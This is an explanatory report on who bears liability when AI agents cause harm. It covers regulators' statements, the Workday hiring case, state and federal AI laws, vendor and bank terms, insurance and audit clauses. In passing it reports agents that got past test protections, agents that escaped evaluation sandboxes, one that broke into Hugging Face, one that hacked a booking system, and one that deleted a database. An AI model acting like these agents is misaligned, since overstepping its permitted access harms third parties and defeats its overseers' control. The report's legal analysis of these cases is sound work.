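On 30 October 2026, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement covers personal AI agents and how existing law applies to them. The statement therefore matters more to a bank whose customers send their own agents to move money than to a utility running an agent on its billing records. None of the four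 regulates electricity supply. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

Individual regulators have been more specific. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms must work out which of these activities require authorization. The FCA addressed its guidance to technology providers as well as regulated firms. The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that got past protections during testing. Neely (2026) quotes an ICO director in *AI agents* saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has not found any of these firms in breach, and it concedes that current ways of training models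 are hard to reconcile with data protection law.

British regulators warned in a March 2026 paper that accountability could fragment across model providers, system providers and deployers, according to the law firm Ashurst. Their guidance addresses this by giving the customer one firm to pursue and leaving that firm to settle matters with its suppliers.

In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarizes his view as that giving software the power to act does not make the software responsible. Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried before Congress passes new laws.

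The comparison with a tool fits well when an agent carries out a bad instruction. It fits less well when a utility tells its agent to schedule overdue accounts and the agent picks a clinic that has paid. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Zweifel-Keegan calls this a de facto federal standard, which seems premature for remarks at a conference, but the advice is sensible because a deployer can keep such logs without the vendor's help.

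Ferguson has been more cautious about penalizing vendors. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that the FTC should not penalize a developer because others might misuse a general tool. The FTC later withdrew the order under Ferguson's leadership. By October 2026, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, reportedly over agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation is consistent with Ferguson's remarks about tools, because OpenAI was running its own model when the model broke into Hugging Face, so it was both deployer and developer.

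Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

A deployer may still have defenses unrelated to AI, and utilities have some of the strongest. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a tenant's claim against the power company for a fall on a dark staircase during the 1977 blackout. The landlord held the electricity contract for the stairs, so the company owed the tenant no duty there, even though a jury in another case had found it grossly negligent. The clinic can sue the utility under its supply contract, but in New York the utility might owe an injured patient nothing.

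### Workday as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every application failed. In 2023, he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

US employment discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, so the alleged agent was Workday, not its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the argument that Workday could be an agent in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

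Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that the reasoning starts from the rule that an employer cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to a third party. The third party can then be liable in its own right. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* traces the third party's liability to a decision about 40 years old on functions "traditionally exercised by an employer". The remaining question was whether Workday performed such a function. Mobley alleged that its software recommended some applicants and rejected others, and did not merely apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. An applicant could suspect from that timing, without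 access to the model, that no recruiter had read the application.

At that stage, a court assumes that the facts alleged are true, so the order established only that a vendor *can* be liable. Later rulings widened the case:

- In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. As reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the judge held that evidence common to all of them could show whether the system disadvantaged older people, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations.
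- In March 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that are neutral on their face but harm older people. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken Workday's side on this question, so it may well come up again on appeal.
- In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report the holding that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers were liable too.

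The June ruling is the most useful for victims of other AI systems because it separates the vendor's liability from the deployer's. A claimant would not first have to prove that an employer who knew nothing about the software broke the law.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse permission for wider class actions that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it is a vendor and made none of the decisions. It says the three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

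These arguments show how dividing responsibility among many parties can defeat a claim even after a court has accepted the legal theory. The applicants have had access to Workday's data through discovery, in which each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. But discovery covers only records that exist, and Workday says that the data contains no ages, that the applicants' expert therefore could not analyze age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation.

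Workday adds that applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The comparison would have to show how often older and younger applicants advanced at each group of employers. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

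Private claimants have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights law against practices that are discriminatory only in effect. Claims based on discriminatory effect suit people who can't see inside a system, because they don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

The reasoning in *Mobley* would be hard to apply to the clinic's complaint, because it rests on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents and the complaint is about a mistake, not discrimination. The integrator may be acting on the utility's behalf when its product schedules disconnections, but the clinic would still have to show that the integrator did something wrong.

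### California's ban on blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The integrator, the model developer and the utility therefore could not defend themselves by arguing that the integrator's agent chose the clinic by itself.

The law removes one defense but does not create a new claim, so the clinic would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. So the integrator could not blame the agent, but it could blame the utility for letting the agent issue orders without limits.

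AB 316 leaves the division of liability between defendants to California's general rules. Under those rules, each defendant at fault can be liable for all the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own percentage of non-economic losses, such as pain. Suppose a patient has $600,000 of economic loss and $400,000 of non-economic loss, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the utility, 30% to the integrator and 20% to the model developer. If the integrator is insolvent, the patient can still collect the full $600,000 from the other two, but cannot collect the integrator's 30% share of the non-economic loss, which is $120,000.

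Courts make an exception when several firms supplied the same defective product, and hold each responsible for the whole. US courts have not settled when to treat AI software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida did so for parts of a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. The judge also let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had helped build its own models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will rule on either point in that case.

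### Colorado's division of duties

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that gave developers and deployers separate duties. Both had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare.

| Duty in the 2024 act | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Give deployers information on training data, limitations and testing | Complete regular impact assessments |
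| Information for the public | Publish a summary of its high-risk systems | Tell people when a system helps make a decision about them |
| After a problem | Tell the attorney general and known deployers | Tell the attorney general, and offer people an appeal against adverse decisions |

This division gives the deployer some of the information it lacks. But the 2024 act covered only discrimination, and it left enforcement to the attorney general, so victims could not sue under it. The legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026 and reopened negotiations over its content. A deployer relying on any of these duties would need to check the text now in force.

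The FTC has objected to Colorado's approach. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, the agency thinks the state's act exposes AI companies to liability when their customers' use of AI produces discriminatory results, which could lead developers to alter their models' outputs. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* reports that, in the FTC's proposed view, complying with such a state law would be no defense to a federal claim of deceiving consumers. A developer that adjusted its model to protect deployers in Colorado might then face an FTC claim. However, the policy statement was only a proposal, and even a final one would not bind courts.

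### Federal proposals

Three federal proposals would divide the losses in very different ways.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of defective systems, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse them | Senate bill from September 2025, not law |
| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI for clients, if the developer has made the required disclosures | Senate bill from June 2025, not law |
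| SAFE AI Act | Developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, not law |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective design or missing warnings. Of the three, it is the closest to the rule that worked in the earlier example, because it would make deployers liable mainly for their own conduct, some of which a court can check. But a deployer that carelessly gave an unmodified system far too much access might not be liable as a deployer under the bill, leaving the victim to rely on state law.

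Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect a developer from civil claims when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its system for a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's specification and a description of its performance, and document its known limitations and failures. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The bill would benefit deployers by giving them more information than they get now. It would also put the remaining loss on the doctor, who can read a list of known failures but can do nothing about the ones the developer never found. The bill would not protect the vendors of a disconnection agent, because the utility's billing clerks are not licensed professionals.

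Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act draft focuses on agents that do something nobody asked for. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A clinic that an agent wrongly disconnects seems to be the kind of third party the draft is meant to cover, but much would depend on what counts as "unintended", since the integrator could argue that the agent was doing its job, though badly.

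The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the AI LEAD and RISE Acts have not passed by then, they will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### India

Indian claimants rely mainly on the Consumer Protection Act 2019, which covers defective products and poor services. The act lists electricity supply as a service, so a household could claim against the utility without mentioning AI. Under the act, someone who buys a service for a commercial purpose is not a consumer, so a large private clinic would probably have to use contract law. A doctor earning a living from a small practice might still count as a consumer.

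Electricity law also requires a utility to give 15 clear days' written notice before cutting off a customer for non-payment. If the agent skipped the notice, the disconnection was unlawful regardless of how the model worked internally.

A claim against the vendor would be harder because the act's rules on defects suit physical goods. A consumer commission can have a laboratory test a sealed sample of a product, but it cannot seal a sample of a model that runs on a vendor's servers and changes every few weeks.

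The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, regulates many deployers directly. In August 2025, a committee it appointed published the FREE-AI report on AI in finance, with 26 recommendations. The committee proposed that banks remain liable for their customers' losses, but that supervisors treat a bank leniently after a first failure if it had taken suitable precautions, such as audits, adversarial testing and incident reporting. Repeated failures or gross negligence would end the leniency.

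This arrangement separates compensation from punishment. The customer gets paid without having to prove fault, while the bank has a reason to take precautions that a supervisor can verify and to report incidents it might otherwise hide. The vendor has little added reason to be careful unless the bank can recover the money from the vendor. The committee's recommendations are also not binding until the Reserve Bank turns them into rules.

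### Proving carelessness from the outside

Ryan Calo predicts that US courts will require proof of negligence. A claimant would then have to identify a fault in the vendor's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the evidence for that is mostly in the vendor's files. Calo told Axios that negligence is even harder to prove while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, since a court needs something to compare the vendor with. But Calo expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

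Anat Lior is more optimistic about proof, as the earlier example of an autonomous vehicle running a red light showed. The common law has long allowed courts to infer fault from an accident in this way, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Traditionally, the claimant must show that such accidents rarely happen without carelessness, that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the accident, and that the claimant did not contribute to it.

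The first condition depends on how often careful vendors have the same accident. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a wrongful disconnection was 10% if nobody took care and 2% if everybody did. Suppose 900 of 1,000 vendor-deployer pairs take care. The 100 careless pairs would have 10 accidents a year and the 900 careful ones 18. Only 10 of the 28 accidents, or 36%, would involve careless pairs, which falls short of the "more likely than not" that a civil claim requires. If half of the pairs were careless, the figure would be 83%. Running a red light is better evidence of carelessness because a carefully built vehicle should almost never do it. An agent disconnecting every clinic in a city on one afternoon would be similarly strong evidence.

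Exclusive control is the bigger obstacle, because several firms control different parts of an agent. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's highest court relaxed this condition for a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say which of the doctors and nurses was to blame, so the court required all of them to explain their conduct. The clinic is in much the same position. But courts have applied *Ybarra* narrowly. The doctors and nurses also shared a duty to their patient, and a model developer abroad would deny owing the clinic such a duty.

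Claims that depend on intent are even harder. Axios describes an Australian case in which an agent, asked to get a user into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The main US hacking statute applies only to a person who intentionally accesses a computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The user intended to attend a class and the developer intended to sell a useful assistant, so it is hard to find anyone who intended the break-in. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

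### Routes that work without the vendor's records

A claimant without the vendor's records does best with a claim that depends on what the agent did, not on why.

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant needs | Does it work without the vendor's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or consumer law | Deployer | The promise or rule, and proof of what happened | Usually |
| Discrimination in effect | Deployer, or a vendor acting for it | Results for different groups | Only if someone recorded them |
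| Complaint to a regulator | Deployer or vendor | Enough to start an investigation | Yes, but compensation is uncertain |
| Negligence by inference | Whoever controlled the cause | An accident that careful firms rarely have | Sometimes |
| Ordinary negligence | Vendor | Evidence of what the vendor failed to do | Rarely |

In the United States, a claimant whose case survives a motion to dismiss can demand the vendor's records through discovery. A small external clue, such as the rejection email in *Mobley*, can help a case get that far. But discovery is slow and expensive, and a clinic with $20,000 of spoiled vaccines would not find a lawyer willing to spend three years on the case.

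In all four countries, the clinic's best claim is therefore against the utility, under the supply contract or the rules on disconnection. The clinic needs its payment receipts and the time the power went off. The utility may have a good defense in its terms of supply, but blaming the agent is not a defense. If the utility has to pay, it will be the one seeking compensation without the vendor's records, and whether it can recover the money depends largely on its contract with the integrator.

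## Liability caps, indemnities and insurance

The utility's contract with the integrator determines how much of the clinic's compensation the utility can get back from the integrator, but it cannot reduce the clinic's claim, because the clinic never agreed to it. Under the large model developers' standard terms, a business customer can usually recover no more than it paid the developer in the past year, and may recover nothing. Insurance might cover the rest, but since January 2026 US insurers have had ready-made wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

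### The standard terms

A firm that builds on Claude accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add rules for beta (trial) products and cloud platforms. OpenAI's Services Agreement contains the general terms for business customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover particular products and prevail if the two conflict. Both companies also give an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of claim. The table shows clause numbers in brackets.

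| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Online on 23 November 2026 | Agreement of May 2025, Service terms of 13 November 2026 |
| Promise about quality | None, the service comes "as is" (L.2) | The service will broadly match its documentation (12.1) |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months (L.3) | The same (14.2) |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data (L.3) | Indirect losses, including lost profits (14.1) |
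| Exception to the cap for gross negligence | None stated | Yes (14.2) |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims (K.1) | Intellectual property claims (13.1) |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its inputs or to forbidden uses (K.2) | Claims related to its content, its applications or use in breach of the agreement (13.2) |
| Who must check outputs | Customer (D.3) | Customer (4.3) |
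| Beta products | No indemnity, and a cap of $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less (B) | No indemnity and no liability (12.3) |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record of the terms in May 2026, shows the same 12-month cap as OpenAI's 2025 agreement.

Both caps depend on what the customer has paid, however large the harm. If a customer paying $100,000 a year suffers a loss after two months, the cap is about $16,700. OpenAI's promise about documentation at least gives customers something to enforce, though documentation seldom includes a promise that a model will never misread a bill. Anthropic's customers would have to base a claim on something else, such as negligence. Companies often release new agent features as previews, and under the beta terms a deployer that connects one to its live systems has almost no contractual protection.

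A deployer that buys from an integrator has even less protection. xAI's enterprise agreement makes its customer responsible for every end user and creates no contract between xAI and those users. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind the integrator's customers to the latest version of Anthropic's terms, including the warning to check outputs independently. A utility that signed one would take on duties set by a company it had never dealt with, probably without gaining any right to sue that company.

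Cloud hosts use similar caps. In 2025, Amazon Web Services' standard agreement capped liability at 12 months' fees for the service that led to the claim, which can be far less than the customer's whole bill. If a company paid $1,000 a year to store a database that its entire business depended on, the cap would be $1,000. Buying a model through a cloud host also adds another contract, because Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the platforms that Amazon and Google run.

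### Why vendors cover copyright claims

Most large vendors introduced copyright indemnities around 2023. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google as having done so before Anthropic. Customers feared lawsuits over training data they had not chosen and could not see, so it made sense for vendors to take on that risk.

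A customer loses OpenAI's indemnity for outputs if it ignores or disables the safety features OpenAI provides, modifies the output, or uses output that it should have known was infringing. These conditions are close to the rule that worked in the earlier example.

A vendor could write a similar indemnity for agents, covering harmful actions unless the deployer had removed an approval step or given the agent access it didn't need. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers this in its standard terms. One likely reason is that the possible damage depends on what the deployer connects to the agent, which the vendor can't see. But the vendor could cap the indemnity at a fixed sum, as insurers do.

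### Responsibility for an agent's actions

OpenAI's terms now include a section on "dots and agentic features" (Section 14), which makes customers responsible for the actions these features take on their behalf, and for providing limits, instructions and review that suit the task. Customers are also responsible for purchases and must raise any errors with the bank or payment provider.

A customer might still argue that an agent was not acting "on your behalf" when it did something the customer had forbidden. PocketOS could have argued this about its deleted database, although it was using a different developer's model. Anthropic's business terms have no section on agents, but they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account (D.5). Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are more explicit and make individuals responsible for the actions Claude takes for them.

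The cloud host Vercel's marketplace terms go further. According to *Updates to legal terms*, a Vercel notice reposted on a web forum, a customer's "authorized users" now include third-party tools, and the customer is bound by what those tools do. Under such a clause, an agent's command to delete a database would count as the customer's own.

Many buyers don't realize that they may be unable to hold the model provider responsible if their agent misbehaves. The security newsletter secureagentics describes a chief executive who assumed the company could. The newsletter also points out that a British deployer is normally the "controller" of any personal data its agent handles, so it must itself report a leak to the regulator, regardless of its contract.

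### JPMorgan and customers' own agents

Banks have begun to write similar terms for the agents their customers use. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reports only that responsibility for misuse "could shift". In Hong's account of that day's earnings call, *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026), chief executive Jamie Dimon announces that the bank is blocking outside agents but does not discuss who pays.

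JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* are clearer than the news reports. They make anyone who uses an AI agent responsible for its errors, including when it misreads instructions, does something unintended or exceeds the authority it was given. The clause covers agents that customers bring to the bank, not the bank's own. It closes the gap that OpenAI's wording may leave. It was online by early September, so it was not a new policy announced in October.

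The customer doesn't always bear the loss. The same terms preserve the bank's duties under other laws, and US law limits what consumers lose through unauthorized electronic transfers. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days generally loses no more than $50, and no contract can waive that protection. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the access details to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear how this exception applies to software. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that finance lawyers expect AI agents to test these laws and lead to litigation. These consumer protections don't cover business accounts.

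Other banks have made similar changes. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a customer's AI tool as if the customer had made them (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). A customer who lets another person use an account is also responsible for what that person does through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. Several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026). A small business whose agent pays the wrong supplier may therefore be unable to recover the loss from either the bank or the agent's vendor.

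### How common these terms are

TermScout, which sells contract ratings and certification, published figures on AI vendors' contracts in March 2025 through CodeX, Stanford's center for legal technology. It found that 88% of vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. By this measure, the large model developers' copyright indemnities and OpenAI's promise about documentation are better than what most vendors offer. TermScout benefits if buyers think contracts need rating, but its figures are consistent with the terms described above.

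*Limitation of Liability*, a wider count by ConductAtlas, found comparable limits at 287 of the 352 online platforms it tracks (82%). ConductAtlas sells a service that monitors changes in platforms' terms, and it uses a language model to write at least some of its summaries.

Standard terms also vary with the type of buyer. An individual who uses ChatGPT can recover up to $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Shops that supply product listings can recover no more than $1,000 under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*. A large bank can negotiate, and might obtain a separate, higher cap for data breaches (a "super-cap"), an exception for gross negligence, or an indemnity for regulatory claims. But even OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers keeps the standard clause that makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

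A utility paying $100,000 a year has little bargaining power with a model developer but may have more with a small integrator that needs the sale. The utility would obviously ask for a liability cap set at a multiple of the likely harm instead of the fees. But a promise of $1,000,000 from an integrator with $100,000 in the bank is worth little unless insurance covers it.

### Tracing a $1,000,000 judgment

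Suppose the clinic wins a $1,000,000 judgment against the utility, whose contract caps the integrator's liability at a year's fees of $100,000. After paying the clinic, the utility can claim against the integrator, but it has to show that the integrator broke a promise or was careless, which is difficult if the contract supplied the agent "as is". The integrator may also argue that the judgment is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Courts don't always agree on when money owed to a third party is a direct loss, so a careful buyer has the contract list it as one. If the utility wins both arguments, it recovers only the capped $100,000.

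The integrator can then try to recover that $100,000 from the model developer. The cap is less of an obstacle here because it depends on the total the integrator paid the developer to serve all its customers. If the integrator has 50 customers like the utility and spends $1,500,000 a year on the model, the $100,000 is well under the cap. It is harder for the integrator to show that the developer broke a promise.

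| What the claimants can prove | Utility bears | Integrator bears | Model developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach by the integrator | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A breach by the integrator only | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Breaches by both the integrator and the developer | $900,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Gross negligence by the integrator, where this lifts the cap | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The clinic receives the full $1,000,000 in every row, provided the utility can pay. The developer's cap becomes a problem when many customers have losses at once. If a bad update makes the agent disconnect clinics at all 50 utilities, and each utility recovers $100,000, the integrator owes $5,000,000 and can recover at most $1,500,000. The $3,500,000 shortfall could easily bankrupt it. As the earlier example showed, a low cap also removes much of a vendor's reason to test.

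The clinic could instead sue the model developer directly, since the cap doesn't bind the clinic. But OpenAI's agreement requires the integrator to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to the integrator's own application, and the cap doesn't apply to indemnities. The integrator could then owe OpenAI both its legal costs and the damages. Anthropic's clause is narrower: it covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to forbidden uses, and excludes those that arise from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. The newsletter secureagentics incorrectly describes it as covering claims from the customer's use of outputs. Anthropic might still argue that a claim about a misread billing record is "related to" an input.

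Both companies send most customer disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so the utility might get its $100,000 without other utilities learning what went wrong.

### When the law overrides a cap

Most legal systems refuse to enforce some limits on liability, even between businesses. Anthropic's terms put most customers outside Europe under California law, which forbids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's highest court held that this ban also applies to contracts that only cap damages for willful injury. The ruling does not affect caps on damages for ordinary breach of contract. California courts may also refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care.

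German courts are stricter and generally strike out standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence, even in contracts between businesses. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and requires many other limits in standard terms to be reasonable. When a term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court considers the vendor's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. A British utility could rely on these rules against a British integrator, but Anthropic's terms place its British customers under Irish law.

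These rules help least when the vendor's carelessness is ordinary. A developer that tests reasonably and misses a failure that happens once in 10,000 actions is not grossly negligent. It might be if it knew about the failure and ignored it, but the proof would be in its own files. The EU's ban on limiting liability toward injured people does not cover the utility's claim for its own losses.

### AI exclusions in liability policies

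After the integrator has paid $100,000, the utility still has to pay $900,000. Its general liability insurance would traditionally have covered some of this, such as a patient's injury or the clinic's spoiled vaccines. But in January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text or code, so the exclusion would probably apply to an agent built on a language model.

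Some insurers have drafted wider exclusions. W. R. Berkley drafted one for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, and it applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI, but said in November 2025 that it had no plans to do so yet. A utility has to read its policy at each renewal because an AI exclusion may be added as a single extra page.

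Insurers mainly worry about many claims arriving at once. They can cover a fire at one warehouse because it seldom coincides with fires at a thousand others, but one faulty model update could affect every deployer of that model on the same day.

Cyber insurance may not cover the losses that liability caps and indemnities leave uncompensated. Many cyber policies cover security breaches, and an agent that disconnects a clinic using its own valid credentials has not breached security.

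### Cover for agent failures

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025, Armilla began selling a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched that July with a plan to combine insurance, a safety standard and audits of AI agents.

Performance cover usually pays only if the system's measured performance declines. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% when the policy began to 85% later. Such cover suits a call center better than the clinic. If the agent wrongly disconnects one customer in 10,000 both before and after the policy starts, its performance has not declined, so such a policy might pay nothing for the clinic.

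Before insuring an agent, underwriters typically want to know what it can do without approval, who supervises it, what tests it has passed, what logs exist and what the vendor has promised. A utility can answer most of these questions from its own records, but it should be careful about answering for its vendor. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a second check on each login. The parties agreed to cancel the policy, which left the customer without cover. A deployer that relies on a sales brochure to declare its vendor's model "fully tested" risks the same result.

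### Insurers as private regulators

Some legal scholars think insurers can do part of a regulator's job. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers have the information and the financial incentive to make their customers more careful. The classic example is the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, whose engineers inspected the boilers it insured. But Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to reduce risk, and can protect themselves more cheaply in other ways, such as by excluding it from coverage.

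Cyber insurance offers some support for both views. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a sensible precaution that is easy to check. They also raised prices and reduced cover, so it is hard to tell how much of any later fall in losses was due to the requirement itself. AI insurance does not yet have several years of claims to examine. Its exclusions fit the skeptics' account better.

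The worked example suggests where insurers could help. If an insurer covers the $900,000 the utility would have to bear, and the vendor does no testing, the insurer expects to pay $90,000 a year without the utility's blocking program and $45,000 with it. The insurer can therefore offer a discount larger than the $10,000 the program costs, and send someone to confirm that the program works.

Testing by the vendor would save the utility's insurer another $27,000 a year, more than the $20,000 the testing costs. But the insurer has no contract with the vendor and knows no more about the vendor's testing than the utility does. Suing the integrator after an accident would not help much either, because an insurer that takes over the utility's claim is also bound by the $100,000 cap.

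## Audit rights in contracts and in sector regulation

An audit right lets a buyer examine a supplier's records, systems or premises. With one, the utility and its insurer could find out whether the vendor really tests its agent. European banks must have such a right in contracts for their most important technology, but the utility would have to negotiate for one. An audit right does not guarantee much. For more than 20 years, the British Post Office could demand records from Fujitsu, which supplied its Horizon accounting system, yet hundreds of people were wrongly convicted based on Horizon's figures.

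### What an audit clause has to settle

A clause that only allows an audit "on reasonable notice" leaves the two sides to argue about the audit's other terms after something has gone wrong. Older clauses also rely on visits to the supplier's premises, but a visitor to the building where a model runs would see racks of computers, probably owned by a cloud host. The utility would learn more from testing a copy of the agent and reading a dated history of changes and the vendor's records of past failures.

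| Term | The usual question | What a hosted model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which records, systems and sites? | Test access to the exact version in use, the history of changes to the model, filters and standing instructions, and failures that other customers reported, without their names |
| Trigger | Once a year, or also after a problem? | A change of model, or a fault that the buyer's own reruns have shown |
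| Notice | How many days' warning? | An immediate duty to preserve logs, which may otherwise expire before the audit starts |
| Auditor | The buyer's staff or an outside firm? | Someone who can design tests for a language model and doesn't work for a competitor |
| Cost | Who pays? | The number of test runs and log requests included in the fee, and the price of more |
| Confidentiality | Who may read the report? | Permission to show it to regulators, insurers, courts and people the agent has harmed |
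| Subcontractors | Does the right extend to them? | Matching rights that the integrator has obtained from the model developer and the cloud host |
| Duty to fix | How long does the supplier have? | A retest of the corrected version, and a way to go back to the old one or leave without penalty |

The subcontractor term is the hardest to get because an integrator can't grant access that it doesn't have. If the model developer shows the integrator no test results, the utility's audit right extends only to the integrator. In Europe, Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires written agreements that should eventually help with high-risk systems. When giving notice of an audit, the buyer should announce the date but not the test questions, or the vendor could prepare for them.

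### The price of an effective audit

An audit changes what a vendor does only if a bad result costs the vendor something. In the earlier example with a $100,000 liability cap, the vendor did not test because testing cost it $20,000 a year and saved it $3,000. If the contract adds a penalty for skipping the tests, and the vendor has a one-in-four chance of being audited each year, the penalty has to be at least $68,000, assuming the auditor always notices missing tests. A quarter of that equals the net $17,000 the vendor saves by not testing. If the auditor notices only half the time, the penalty has to be at least $136,000. That is more than the cap, so the clause would not deter the vendor unless the contract exempted the penalty from the cap.

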